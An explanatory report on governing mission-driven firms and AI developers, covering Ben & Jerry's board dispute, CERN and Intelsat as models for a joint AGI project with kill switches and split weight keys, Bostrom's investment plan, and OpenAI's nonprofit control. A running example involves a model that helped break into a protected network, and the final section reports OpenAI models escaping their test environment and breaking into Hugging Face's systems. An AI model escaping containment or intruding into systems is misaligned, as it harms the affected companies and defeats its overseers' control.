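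On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He acknowledged that the authority the agreement gave the board was "in tension" with its limits on the directors' power to sue (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and claim the missed payments for themselves.

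Five days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, all with careers in civil rights or social justice, whom it had found through a search firm. It also signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*, that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokeswoman said Magnum had nothing to do with the appointments, according to ANP's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. Under the terms agreed in 2000, sitting independent directors chose new ones, but by then none were left.

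The brand still speaks out on politics. In September it told Food Processing about an anti-authoritarian campaign and a recent post attacking the Trump administration over postal voting (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). Cohen says it now avoids the criticism that matters most. The new directors will face a real test only when they want to say something Magnum wants to stop.

### Can guardians do too much?

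Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because guardians gain nothing from pursuing the mission while founders, investors and staff with shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree, but add that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. They call this "double trouble" and find it at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in 2023. Having guardians could therefore be worse than having none. Fried and Reiter prefer to let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as at Anthropic, and predict that few firms will choose guardians without this check.

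They concede that harm to investors does not by itself mean failure. A guardian exists to give up some profit for the mission, and Unilever accepted that in writing when it bought Ben & Jerry's. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same weeks, when rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. Its chief executive later left after a failed attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The dispute over selling ice cream in the West Bank cannot explain all of these troubles. Some investors also want the guardians to stay independent. A group of Magnum's shareholders asked how the company would protect the board's independence and warned that the conflict could damage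 the brand, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

The thesis therefore depends on the second half of the charge, that the guardians defeated their own purpose. The evidence for this is strong in the case of the licence. If the board wanted to keep Ben & Jerry's ice cream out of the settlements, the opposite happened. But if it mainly wanted the company to stop taking part, it partly succeeded, since Zinger now runs a separate business without the English trademarks. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. The 2022 defeat also has to be weighed against twenty years of smaller decisions, which the public knows little about because both sides kept them private.

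Three firms are a very small sample, and only two of them had guardians whom investors could not dismiss. If each such arrangement had only a 30% chance of ending badly, both would do so 9% of the time. The sample is small partly because Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose owners' missions are compatible with profit, and Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors. Those choices are reasonable, but they limit the conclusion to firms where mission and profit clash sharply, which probably include any AI company that takes safety seriously.

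Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but does not say which dispute or for which side. Others can check the contracts and court filings, so the disclosure is no reason to reject the history, but it does call for more care with the paper's interpretations of motives, such as its judgment that the board's stand on Israel fell outside the historical mission. The former directors would contest that judgment, and the August ruling did not settle the question because it was based on who could sue.

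The later events suggest that the directors had too little power to carry out their decision. Fried and Reiter, who wrote in May 2026, before the ruling, instead treated them as people whom the owner could not control. But Unilever gave Zinger his rights over the board's objection, stopped the foundation's money and chose every chief executive, and Magnum then rewrote the bylaws that protected the directors' seats. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone had behaved for more than four years as if the directors were unaccountable. That explains how the directors could embarrass the owner and cause so much trouble, but they still could not win a fight with it.

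This suggests that an AI project needs safeguards that Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy would not provide. If investors could have dismissed the Ben & Jerry's directors, they might have prevented the 2021 announcement, but they might also have closed the Waterbury plant. The parties could instead agree in a contract on who decides when a subject falls under both sides' authority, and name an arbitrator to rule before either side makes an announcement. Guardians with a veto over dangerous models would also need their own right to go to court, a budget that management cannot cut, and protection against changes to their terms of office.

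Fried and Reiter also expect that when a guarded firm gives up profitable work, rivals without guardians will take it up. They warn regulators not to count on most firms to install guardians voluntarily. Similarly, most large German companies have worker directors because the law requires them.

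## Could several governments run one AI project together?

Governments can pay for a project themselves and run it together, instead of ordering companies to share control. European states have done this in particle physics since 1954, and a wider group led by the United States did it with communications satellites from 1964 to 2001. People who want several governments to develop AGI together usually start from one of these two precedents.

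### One vote each at CERN

CERN began near Geneva in September 1954 with twelve member states. Each member has one vote in the governing council, however much it pays. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget while some members pay less than 1%. The council decides most questions by simple majority, but it needs the votes of two thirds of all members to set the scale of contributions.

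CERN's largest funders can accept equal votes partly because CERN produces little that can be sold. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. A government that loses a vote may see an experiment its physicists wanted cancelled, but the loss does not give a rival a weapon or a commercial advantage.

A member that leaves CERN takes home its scientists and their knowledge but has no claim on the accelerators. If CERN closed, the remaining members would divide any surplus in proportion to what they had paid, and former members would get nothing. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both largely because of the cost. Spain rejoined in 1983.

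An AI project could copy CERN's rule of one vote per member state but not its rule of publishing results, because criminals could use a dangerous model as soon as its weights were public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a "CERN for AGI" would struggle to keep secrets because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. Under CERN's voting rule, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, would have to accept the same vote as its smallest partner.

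### Votes for use at Intelsat

Intelsat gave the most votes to the country that used its satellites most. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it began when the United States decided to share a technology it could have built alone. The US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, a network that reached poor countries, and an alternative to a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other nations. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements, and COMSAT became Intelsat's manager.

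The members estimated each country's use from its telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls and could also count long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii.

| Period | US share of votes | What an important decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1964 | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | The US plus 12.5%; for some decisions, the US plus 8.5% after 60 days |
| From 1973 | At most 40% | At least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
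| From 2001 | None as a member state | Intelsat was a private company |

Under the interim rules, nobody could outvote the United States, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed allies with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which those three countries could meet by themselves. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members decided most questions unanimously.

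The United States got this favourable deal quickly by promising to renegotiate it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, when talks on permanent terms began. Those terms took effect in February 1973 and appear in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Each member's share of the capital matched its share of total use, subject to a small minimum. Votes on the board, which had about twenty governors, were also based on use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally.

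With 40% of the votes, the United States could still stop a proposal from winning two thirds. But any seventeen of the twenty governors could also pass a proposal, regardless of how many votes they held, so the American governor needed three others on his side to be sure of blocking one. Governments also met in an assembly with one vote per country, but it could only make recommendations on general policy.

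Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. A member that gave notice lost its vote immediately but still owed its share of spending that Intelsat had already authorised. The operating agreement, which CyLaw reproduces, calculated a member's financial interest by multiplying Intelsat's total valuation by the member's investment share. If Intelsat was worth $1 billion, a member with a 5% share had an interest of $50 million, but Intelsat owned all the satellites. The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice in September 1976 and had left by December. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977.

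Intelsat could not forbid competition. A member that planned its own international satellites had to consult the assembly, but the assembly could only make recommendations, and the treaty exempted systems built solely for national security. The Soviet Union, which was not a member, launched a small rival network in 1971. Regional systems followed in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to do the same in poor ones. By 2001 the rich members no longer saw a reason to support it, and Intelsat became a private company.

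The member states kept a claim to the orbital positions and radio frequencies they had held in common, and a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, protects that claim. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) records that several positions "have been lost in the past few years". In the latest case, the government responsible for registering a position asked to cancel it four days before a stronger protection took effect.

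Forethought treats early Intelsat as proof that states can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. That is fair for roughly the first decade, when the allies could not build a rival system and had to accept the best terms they could get. Intelsat's later history suggests that joint control lasts only while members need the shared system more than they need their own.

### The plan for an Intelsat for AGI

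The most detailed plan for a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would aim to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. It would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

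The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. Taiwan, China, other countries and large companies could buy shares later.

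| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not clear |

Votes would be allocated by equity. A simple majority would decide ordinary questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on the values and loyalties that developers give the AI, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

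Members would agree not to train very large models elsewhere without the project's approval. Other countries that accepted the same limit and did not attack members would be in good standing, and would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that nobody would use the technology against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The terms would be temporary, as Intelsat's were at first, and members would have to replace them by 2045, or within five years of AGI if that came sooner.

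### A vote on the failed model

Suppose the project has built the model that helped a tester break into a protected network, and the United States wants to deploy it with extra filters. Suppose also that the eight other founders hold equal shares, countries have bought the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% carries votes. The governments then vote as follows.

| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
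| United States | 52% | |
| Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan | 7.5% | |
| Canada, Germany, Netherlands, South Korea | | 7.5% |
| Countries that bought shares | 15% | 8% |
| Countries in good standing | | 10% |
| Total | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Founders | 5 | 4 |

The motion has well over two thirds of the votes but the support of only five of the nine founders, so it fails. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea block it with a combined 7.5% of the votes. If any one of them changed sides, the United States could deploy the model. The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two thirds, so they could deploy it even if every other country objected.

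The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the requirement for six founders. Under that text the motion would pass, and in some circumstances the United States would need no allies. Before the project sells any of the 23%, the United States holds 52 of the 77 issued shares, or 67.5%, which is more than two thirds if only issued shares count. The result would be the same if companies bought all 23%, since their shares carry no votes. If the reserved shares did not vote either, the United States would have 78%. The founders' rule is therefore the main limit on American power in the plan, and the treaty would have to include it.

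The list of major decisions does not include starting larger training runs or withdrawing a deployed model. Unless the project's safety policy covered these decisions, the United States could use its 52% share to start a risky run or keep a harmful model in use.

### Keeping the strongest member from taking over

A government could ignore the votes, so Forethought adds physical safeguards. The project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder part of the key. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, treats the key as the starting value of a curve and gives each founder one point on that curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it and reveal the key, while five points fit every possible key equally well.

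But a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the method protects stored copies better than running ones. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. American officials who controlled those data centres might be able to copy a model while it was running, and would then not need anyone else's part of the key.

For that case, the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one government could use a switch alone, a single angry leader could shut down the project. The shared keys that Bostrom proposes would avoid this. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would stop if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to withhold theirs to stop the data centres.

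Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the plan, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might refuse such switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States broke the agreement, its partners could destroy their half of the computing power but not the American half. This would make a takeover slower and more expensive but would not prevent it.

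### Would governments agree to it?

The United States depended on no ally for satellite technology when it agreed to share satellites, but it depends on several for AI. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need. Forethought suggests that allies could form a bloc and threaten to withhold such equipment, sell it to China, or close their markets to American AI. In return for joining a shared AI project, the United States would get money, foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips, and control of most decisions.

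According to the plan, such threats are far outside present politics and would become plausible only if leaders believed AGI was close. By then there might be little time to negotiate. Intelsat's interim agreements came two years after the founding law, and the permanent terms took another four years once talks on them began. In the newsletter edition, the author also says he has grown more doubtful that a joint project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development less dramatically than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make it safe.

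### Investors in place of treaties

Bostrom proposes an alternative called open global investment, which needs no treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments everywhere could buy shares, and the country where each company was based would regulate it. Each foreign country, together with its citizens, could own shares only up to some high limit, such as 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. Putting some data centres abroad would make that promise harder to break.

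The plan is meant to rely on property law that courts already enforce, give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company's independence, and offer rivals a stake as an alternative to racing. Bostrom intends it for the period before superintelligence, after which he expects the world to need different institutions.

One objection is that this model largely describes the AI companies that already exist. Bostrom agrees. In his introduction to a later version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly an ideal that the status quo partly meets. He argues that describing it clearly is still useful because people can then compare it with grander schemes, which may lead them to avoid steps such as nationalisation that would leave outsiders worse off. He also says he favours the model without great conviction.

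SpaceX and Anthropic have moved closer to his ideal since he wrote, by selling shares to the public. But their outside investors still have little control, and his own example has the same weakness. In it, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and founders might hold the thousand-vote shares. If 1% of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would hold 91% of the votes. He would prefer votes to be spread widely, but his model doesn't require it.

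Another reader complained that the philosophy seemed to be to let companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that both the company and the host government would have to allow a release, whereas a purely national project would need only the government's approval. That is an advantage if the two disagree, but both might want to release the failed model, the company for the revenue and the government to stay ahead of a rival state. Foreign governments could then only vote their shares or ban the model at home, and neither would protect their hospitals from an attack launched elsewhere. Under the joint project, four worried founders could have blocked the model's deployment everywhere.

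### Which would be harder to break?

A joint project could also slow down more easily, because its members would no longer be competing with one another. Bostrom's plan works with one company or several, though he accepts that with several, a competitor may sell what a cautious company holds back. Neither plan would by itself stop a country outside it from building AGI. A joint project would need every state able to build AGI to join, or a lead large enough to ignore those that didn't.

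The two plans rest on different parts of US law. Bostrom points out that Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, which leaves the other countries without a remedy in American courts. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together. Property has stronger protection because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for what it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

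Compensation protects investors' money but not their influence. If the US government seized an AGI company and paid full price for it, foreign shareholders would have their money but no say over the system. Bostrom's examples of broken treaties include the US seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded the Sioux $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A government that fears domination by another state's AGI might likewise not accept money as a substitute for influence over the system.

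### People with nothing to invest

The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. People with no savings could not buy shares in an AGI company, though Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious groups could buy shares for them. He compares his plan with a project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Ownership of the world's stocks has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. For an American project, it would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none.

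A joint project does better on the same measure. If each government shares its stake equally among its citizens, and countries outside the founding group buy the 23% in proportion to their populations, the coefficient is about 0.60. If the richest 1% of people bought the whole 23% through companies, it would still be about 0.83. Bostrom's figures show that open investment is more equal than nationalisation by one country, but not that it is more equal than shared ownership by many. The figures also leave out taxes, which could redistribute profits under any plan. He concedes that the host country would collect most of the tax on an American company, which gives other countries a reason to prefer a jointly owned project like Intelsat.

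The joint project would still give poor people very little. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, each would receive about $263 million, plus roughly $6 for each inhabitant. India would get a little over $6 a person, and Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, about $26,000. Neither country would have much influence over releases, unlike the nine founders, which together have roughly 9% of the world's population.

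### What governments have done so far

By December 2026, no group of governments was publicly known to control a frontier AI developer together. Governments cooperate on AI mostly by sharing equipment and holding discussions. The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers jointly through EuroHPC, a body they created in 2018, and offer AI start-ups time on them. The governments influence who can use the machines, but a start-up that trains a model on one still decides whether to release it.

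Diplomatic bodies have less power over any particular project. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can warn that a model is dangerous and diplomats can discuss the warning, but neither can stop the model's release. The stake in OpenAI that the Trump administration discussed in 2026 would come closer to giving control, but only to one government.

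## What did nonprofit control achieve at OpenAI?

A charity has legally controlled OpenAI, a leading AI developer, since 2019, although no group of governments controls such a developer. The charity's directors can choose who runs the company, which investors now value at more than $1 trillion. They removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days. A year later, the company planned to end the charity's control, but two state attorneys general persuaded it not to.

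### A charity that took on investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that usually only the directors or the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of those duties. Delaware gives donors no such right. OpenAI's board also chose its own new members.

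In 2018 OpenAI published a charter explaining how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first.

Donations could not pay for the computing power the founders thought they needed, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Staff moved into it and received equity. Investors could buy a share of the profits but could not vote for the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary. The partnership agreement for one part of the business put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and on its website OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as a donation. OpenAI also capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they had put in, and promised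 that its licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors.

The cap on investors' returns was too high to restrain them soon. Microsoft invested about $13 billion, so at the highest multiple, 100 times the investment, it could have received $1.3 trillion. In October 2025 OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, roughly ten times the investment. An investor who expects to stay far below a cap has as much reason to want higher profits as one without a cap.

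### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who was the chair. Dismissing Altman required a majority of four, so the other four directors all had to agree. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The four did not need any investor's consent.

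| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The four directors dismiss Altman, citing a lack of candour, and remove Brockman as chair. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff press the board to bring Altman back. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks stall over who should sit on the board. The directors name a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Late that night Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. |
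| Monday 20 November | Nearly all the staff threaten to follow them unless the directors resign and reinstate Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signs the letter too. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late in the evening the two sides agree that Altman will return under a new board. |

The board had undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman, but three of the four directors who did so lost their seats within a week as a result. Only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the board.

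### Who had power without a vote?

The staff had the most obvious power. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter, more than Fan and Nguyen report. The board appointed two new chief executives in a weekend, but it could not replace more than 700 employees whom competitors would have been glad to hire.

Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites press accounts that Microsoft also assured every OpenAI employee of a job, which made the staff's threat to leave credible, and took a central part in negotiating Altman's return. Microsoft had a financial stake in the outcome, since it had invested in OpenAI and its own share price had dropped on news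 of Altman's dismissal.

Outside investors had influence through a planned sale of employees' shares. OpenAI had never traded on a stock exchange, so employees with valuable shares had few chances to sell them. During the crisis, investors were backing out of such deals and considering valuing the shares at zero. After Altman's return, the investment firm Thrive Capital went ahead with the deal, which closed in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

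The directors could have refused to give in. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But most of the staff would then have continued the same research at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's charter and under directors who answer to ordinary shareholders.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission". In a 2024 podcast interview, she said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said that he had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

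Altman has described the episode as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. He also said he should have handled his disagreement with one former director more gracefully.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though too hastily, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings warrant caution because the firm's client was a board that existed only because Altman had won his dispute with the old one, and because OpenAI did not publish the full report. However, the finding that the old board had acted lawfully was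 unfavorable to Altman.

The lawyers' conclusion and Toner's account conflict less than they appear to, because directors who no longer believe what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model is in dispute. However, OpenAI's directors gave the public and the staff one sentence about candour and almost no evidence, so employees had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to check the accusation against him.

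### Did share ownership cause the revolt?

The Harvard chapter takes its title from "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the process that tends to make companies put profit first even when their shareholders care about society. Suppose a clean company's shares trade at $50, and a bidder who intends to pollute offers $60. A woman with 100 shares dislikes pollution, but her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she takes the extra $1,000. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this will make the company pollute more themselves to keep their jobs.

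The chapter argues that OpenAI had protected itself against pressure for profit from the wrong people. Investors could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, but OpenAI paid employees and Microsoft partly in equity, which made them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or their servers. People on a fixed salary tend to prefer a stable employer, while those with shares gain more from a gamble that succeeds. AI specialists also lose little from one that fails, because they can easily find other work.

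The share sale is the best evidence for this thesis. Employees saw a large payment at risk and demanded the return of the man most likely to save it. But the chapter overstates the rise in value from $29 billion to $80 billion, calling it nearly 300% when it was 176%. It also acknowledges that its account of what happened inside the company is speculative.

Several other explanations fit the same facts. Employees may have admired Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly. Many may have signed because their colleagues had. Suppose an engineer agreed with the board but saw that 600 people had already threatened to leave. If they left, she would be working at a nearly empty company with worthless shares, and if Altman returned, she would be one of the few who had not supported him. She had good reasons to sign whatever she thought of him, and most of those reasons would apply even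 if she owned no shares.

If equity was the main reason staff signed the letter, those with large holdings should have been keener to sign than those with small ones. But more than 90% of staff signed, which leaves too few holdouts to test this. The example of Germany's worker directors suggests that staff can favour growth even without owning shares.

Later events show that ordinary investors mattered more than the chapter assumed when it described the threat from traditional shareholders as "virtually nonexistent". Even without votes, they could withhold funding. When OpenAI set out to change its structure, half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change and lifting the cap on profits.

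The chapter considers tying the number of shares staff receive to safety. An employee might receive 1,200 shares after three years if the company met its safety targets and 800 if it did not. But whoever measured safety would then control everyone's pay, and some dangers might appear only after the three years. The chapter also considers borrowing money that would convert into equity if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holding. The company could then pay its suppliers in cash, but few lenders with billions of dollars to spare would accept such terms.

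### The first plan and the two attorneys general

In late 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit held a "significant" stake. The nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, writes in its *November update* that the plan was meant to make the nonprofit an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

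OpenAI could not simply carry out the restructuring, because it was still a charity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of any Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, then the attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to analyse the deal. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets in his state. Both officials had influence even without winning a lawsuit, because so much of SoftBank's money depended on the restructuring that a long delay could have been very expensive.

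In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Altman rejected the bid, but it suggested how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up control, which made a low payment harder to defend. In May OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all, citing discussions with the two attorneys general as one reason. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

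The nonprofit form's most important achievement was that charity law gave two elected officials a reason to examine the company and something to bargain with, after the directors' own power had failed in 2023. Neither official would have had that authority over OpenAI if its founders had set up an ordinary company in 2015.

### What the Foundation can decide

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation initially owned about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47% or so.

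The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, not from its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the rights attached to Class N.

| Decision | Who has the power |
|---|---|
| Electing the company's directors | The Foundation's board alone |
| Removing them | The Foundation's board |
| Changing the mission, selling the company, or creating most new kinds of share that vote for directors | The company, with the Foundation's written consent |
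| Halting a release or requiring other safety measures | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Giving up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board |

The agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to elect directors but does not use that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

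On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of most public benefit corporations must balance the two, so OpenAI's directors would have a stronger defence if they held back a profitable model. A shareholder could still argue that a particular delay had nothing to do with safety, and the rule does not specify who decides that.

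The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company also in effect requires the committee's approval for the company's actions on safety and security. In the running example of a model that broke into a protected network, the committee could still halt the release even if management recorded the test as a pass.

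Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee at the time of the restructuring, cannot join the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This partly solves the problem the 2023 directors complained about, but it helps only if bad test results reach the company's board.

The two boards could have nearly the same members. The conditions gave OpenAI a year, until October 2026, to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not also serve on the company's board. A director on both boards might approve a launch as a member of the company's board and then have to decide, as a member of the Foundation's, whether that was grounds for removing her. OpenAI must train such directors every year on their duties to the mission, and the company's own chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers.

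The attorneys general kept fewer powers for themselves. California must receive 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California's attorney general may hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and may meet senior company staff every quarter. Delaware must receive advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither state has a contractual veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

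Critics doubted that these rules would change much. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that the for-profit company could end up in charge in many ways, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal was at least an attempt to do so, though its failure supports his wider point. The new conditions give the Foundation better information and a more precise power than the old board had, but they don't stop staff from threatening to leave again.

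### What the Musk verdict left undecided

Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, had meanwhile asked a federal court in Oakland to rule that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them.

On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jurors decided unanimously that he had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The law gave him three years to act, and he did not sue until 2024.

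The jury's role was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She agreed with the jury and dismissed the case. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. That will make an appeal difficult, because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

In Musk's suit against OpenAI, the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to the public by building a business on a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not decide the claim against Microsoft. They did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* reports that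 the dispute was heading to appeal.

The verdict removed one threat to the restructuring but did not vindicate it. It also exposed a weakness in relying on donors to protect the mission. Musk was one of the few who could afford such a lawsuit, and he owned a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's defeat. Unless an appeal revives his claims, the two attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce the mission.

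### Who stopped training in 2026?

The new structure faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. This resembled the running example of the failed model, except that the break-in was real and happened before any release.

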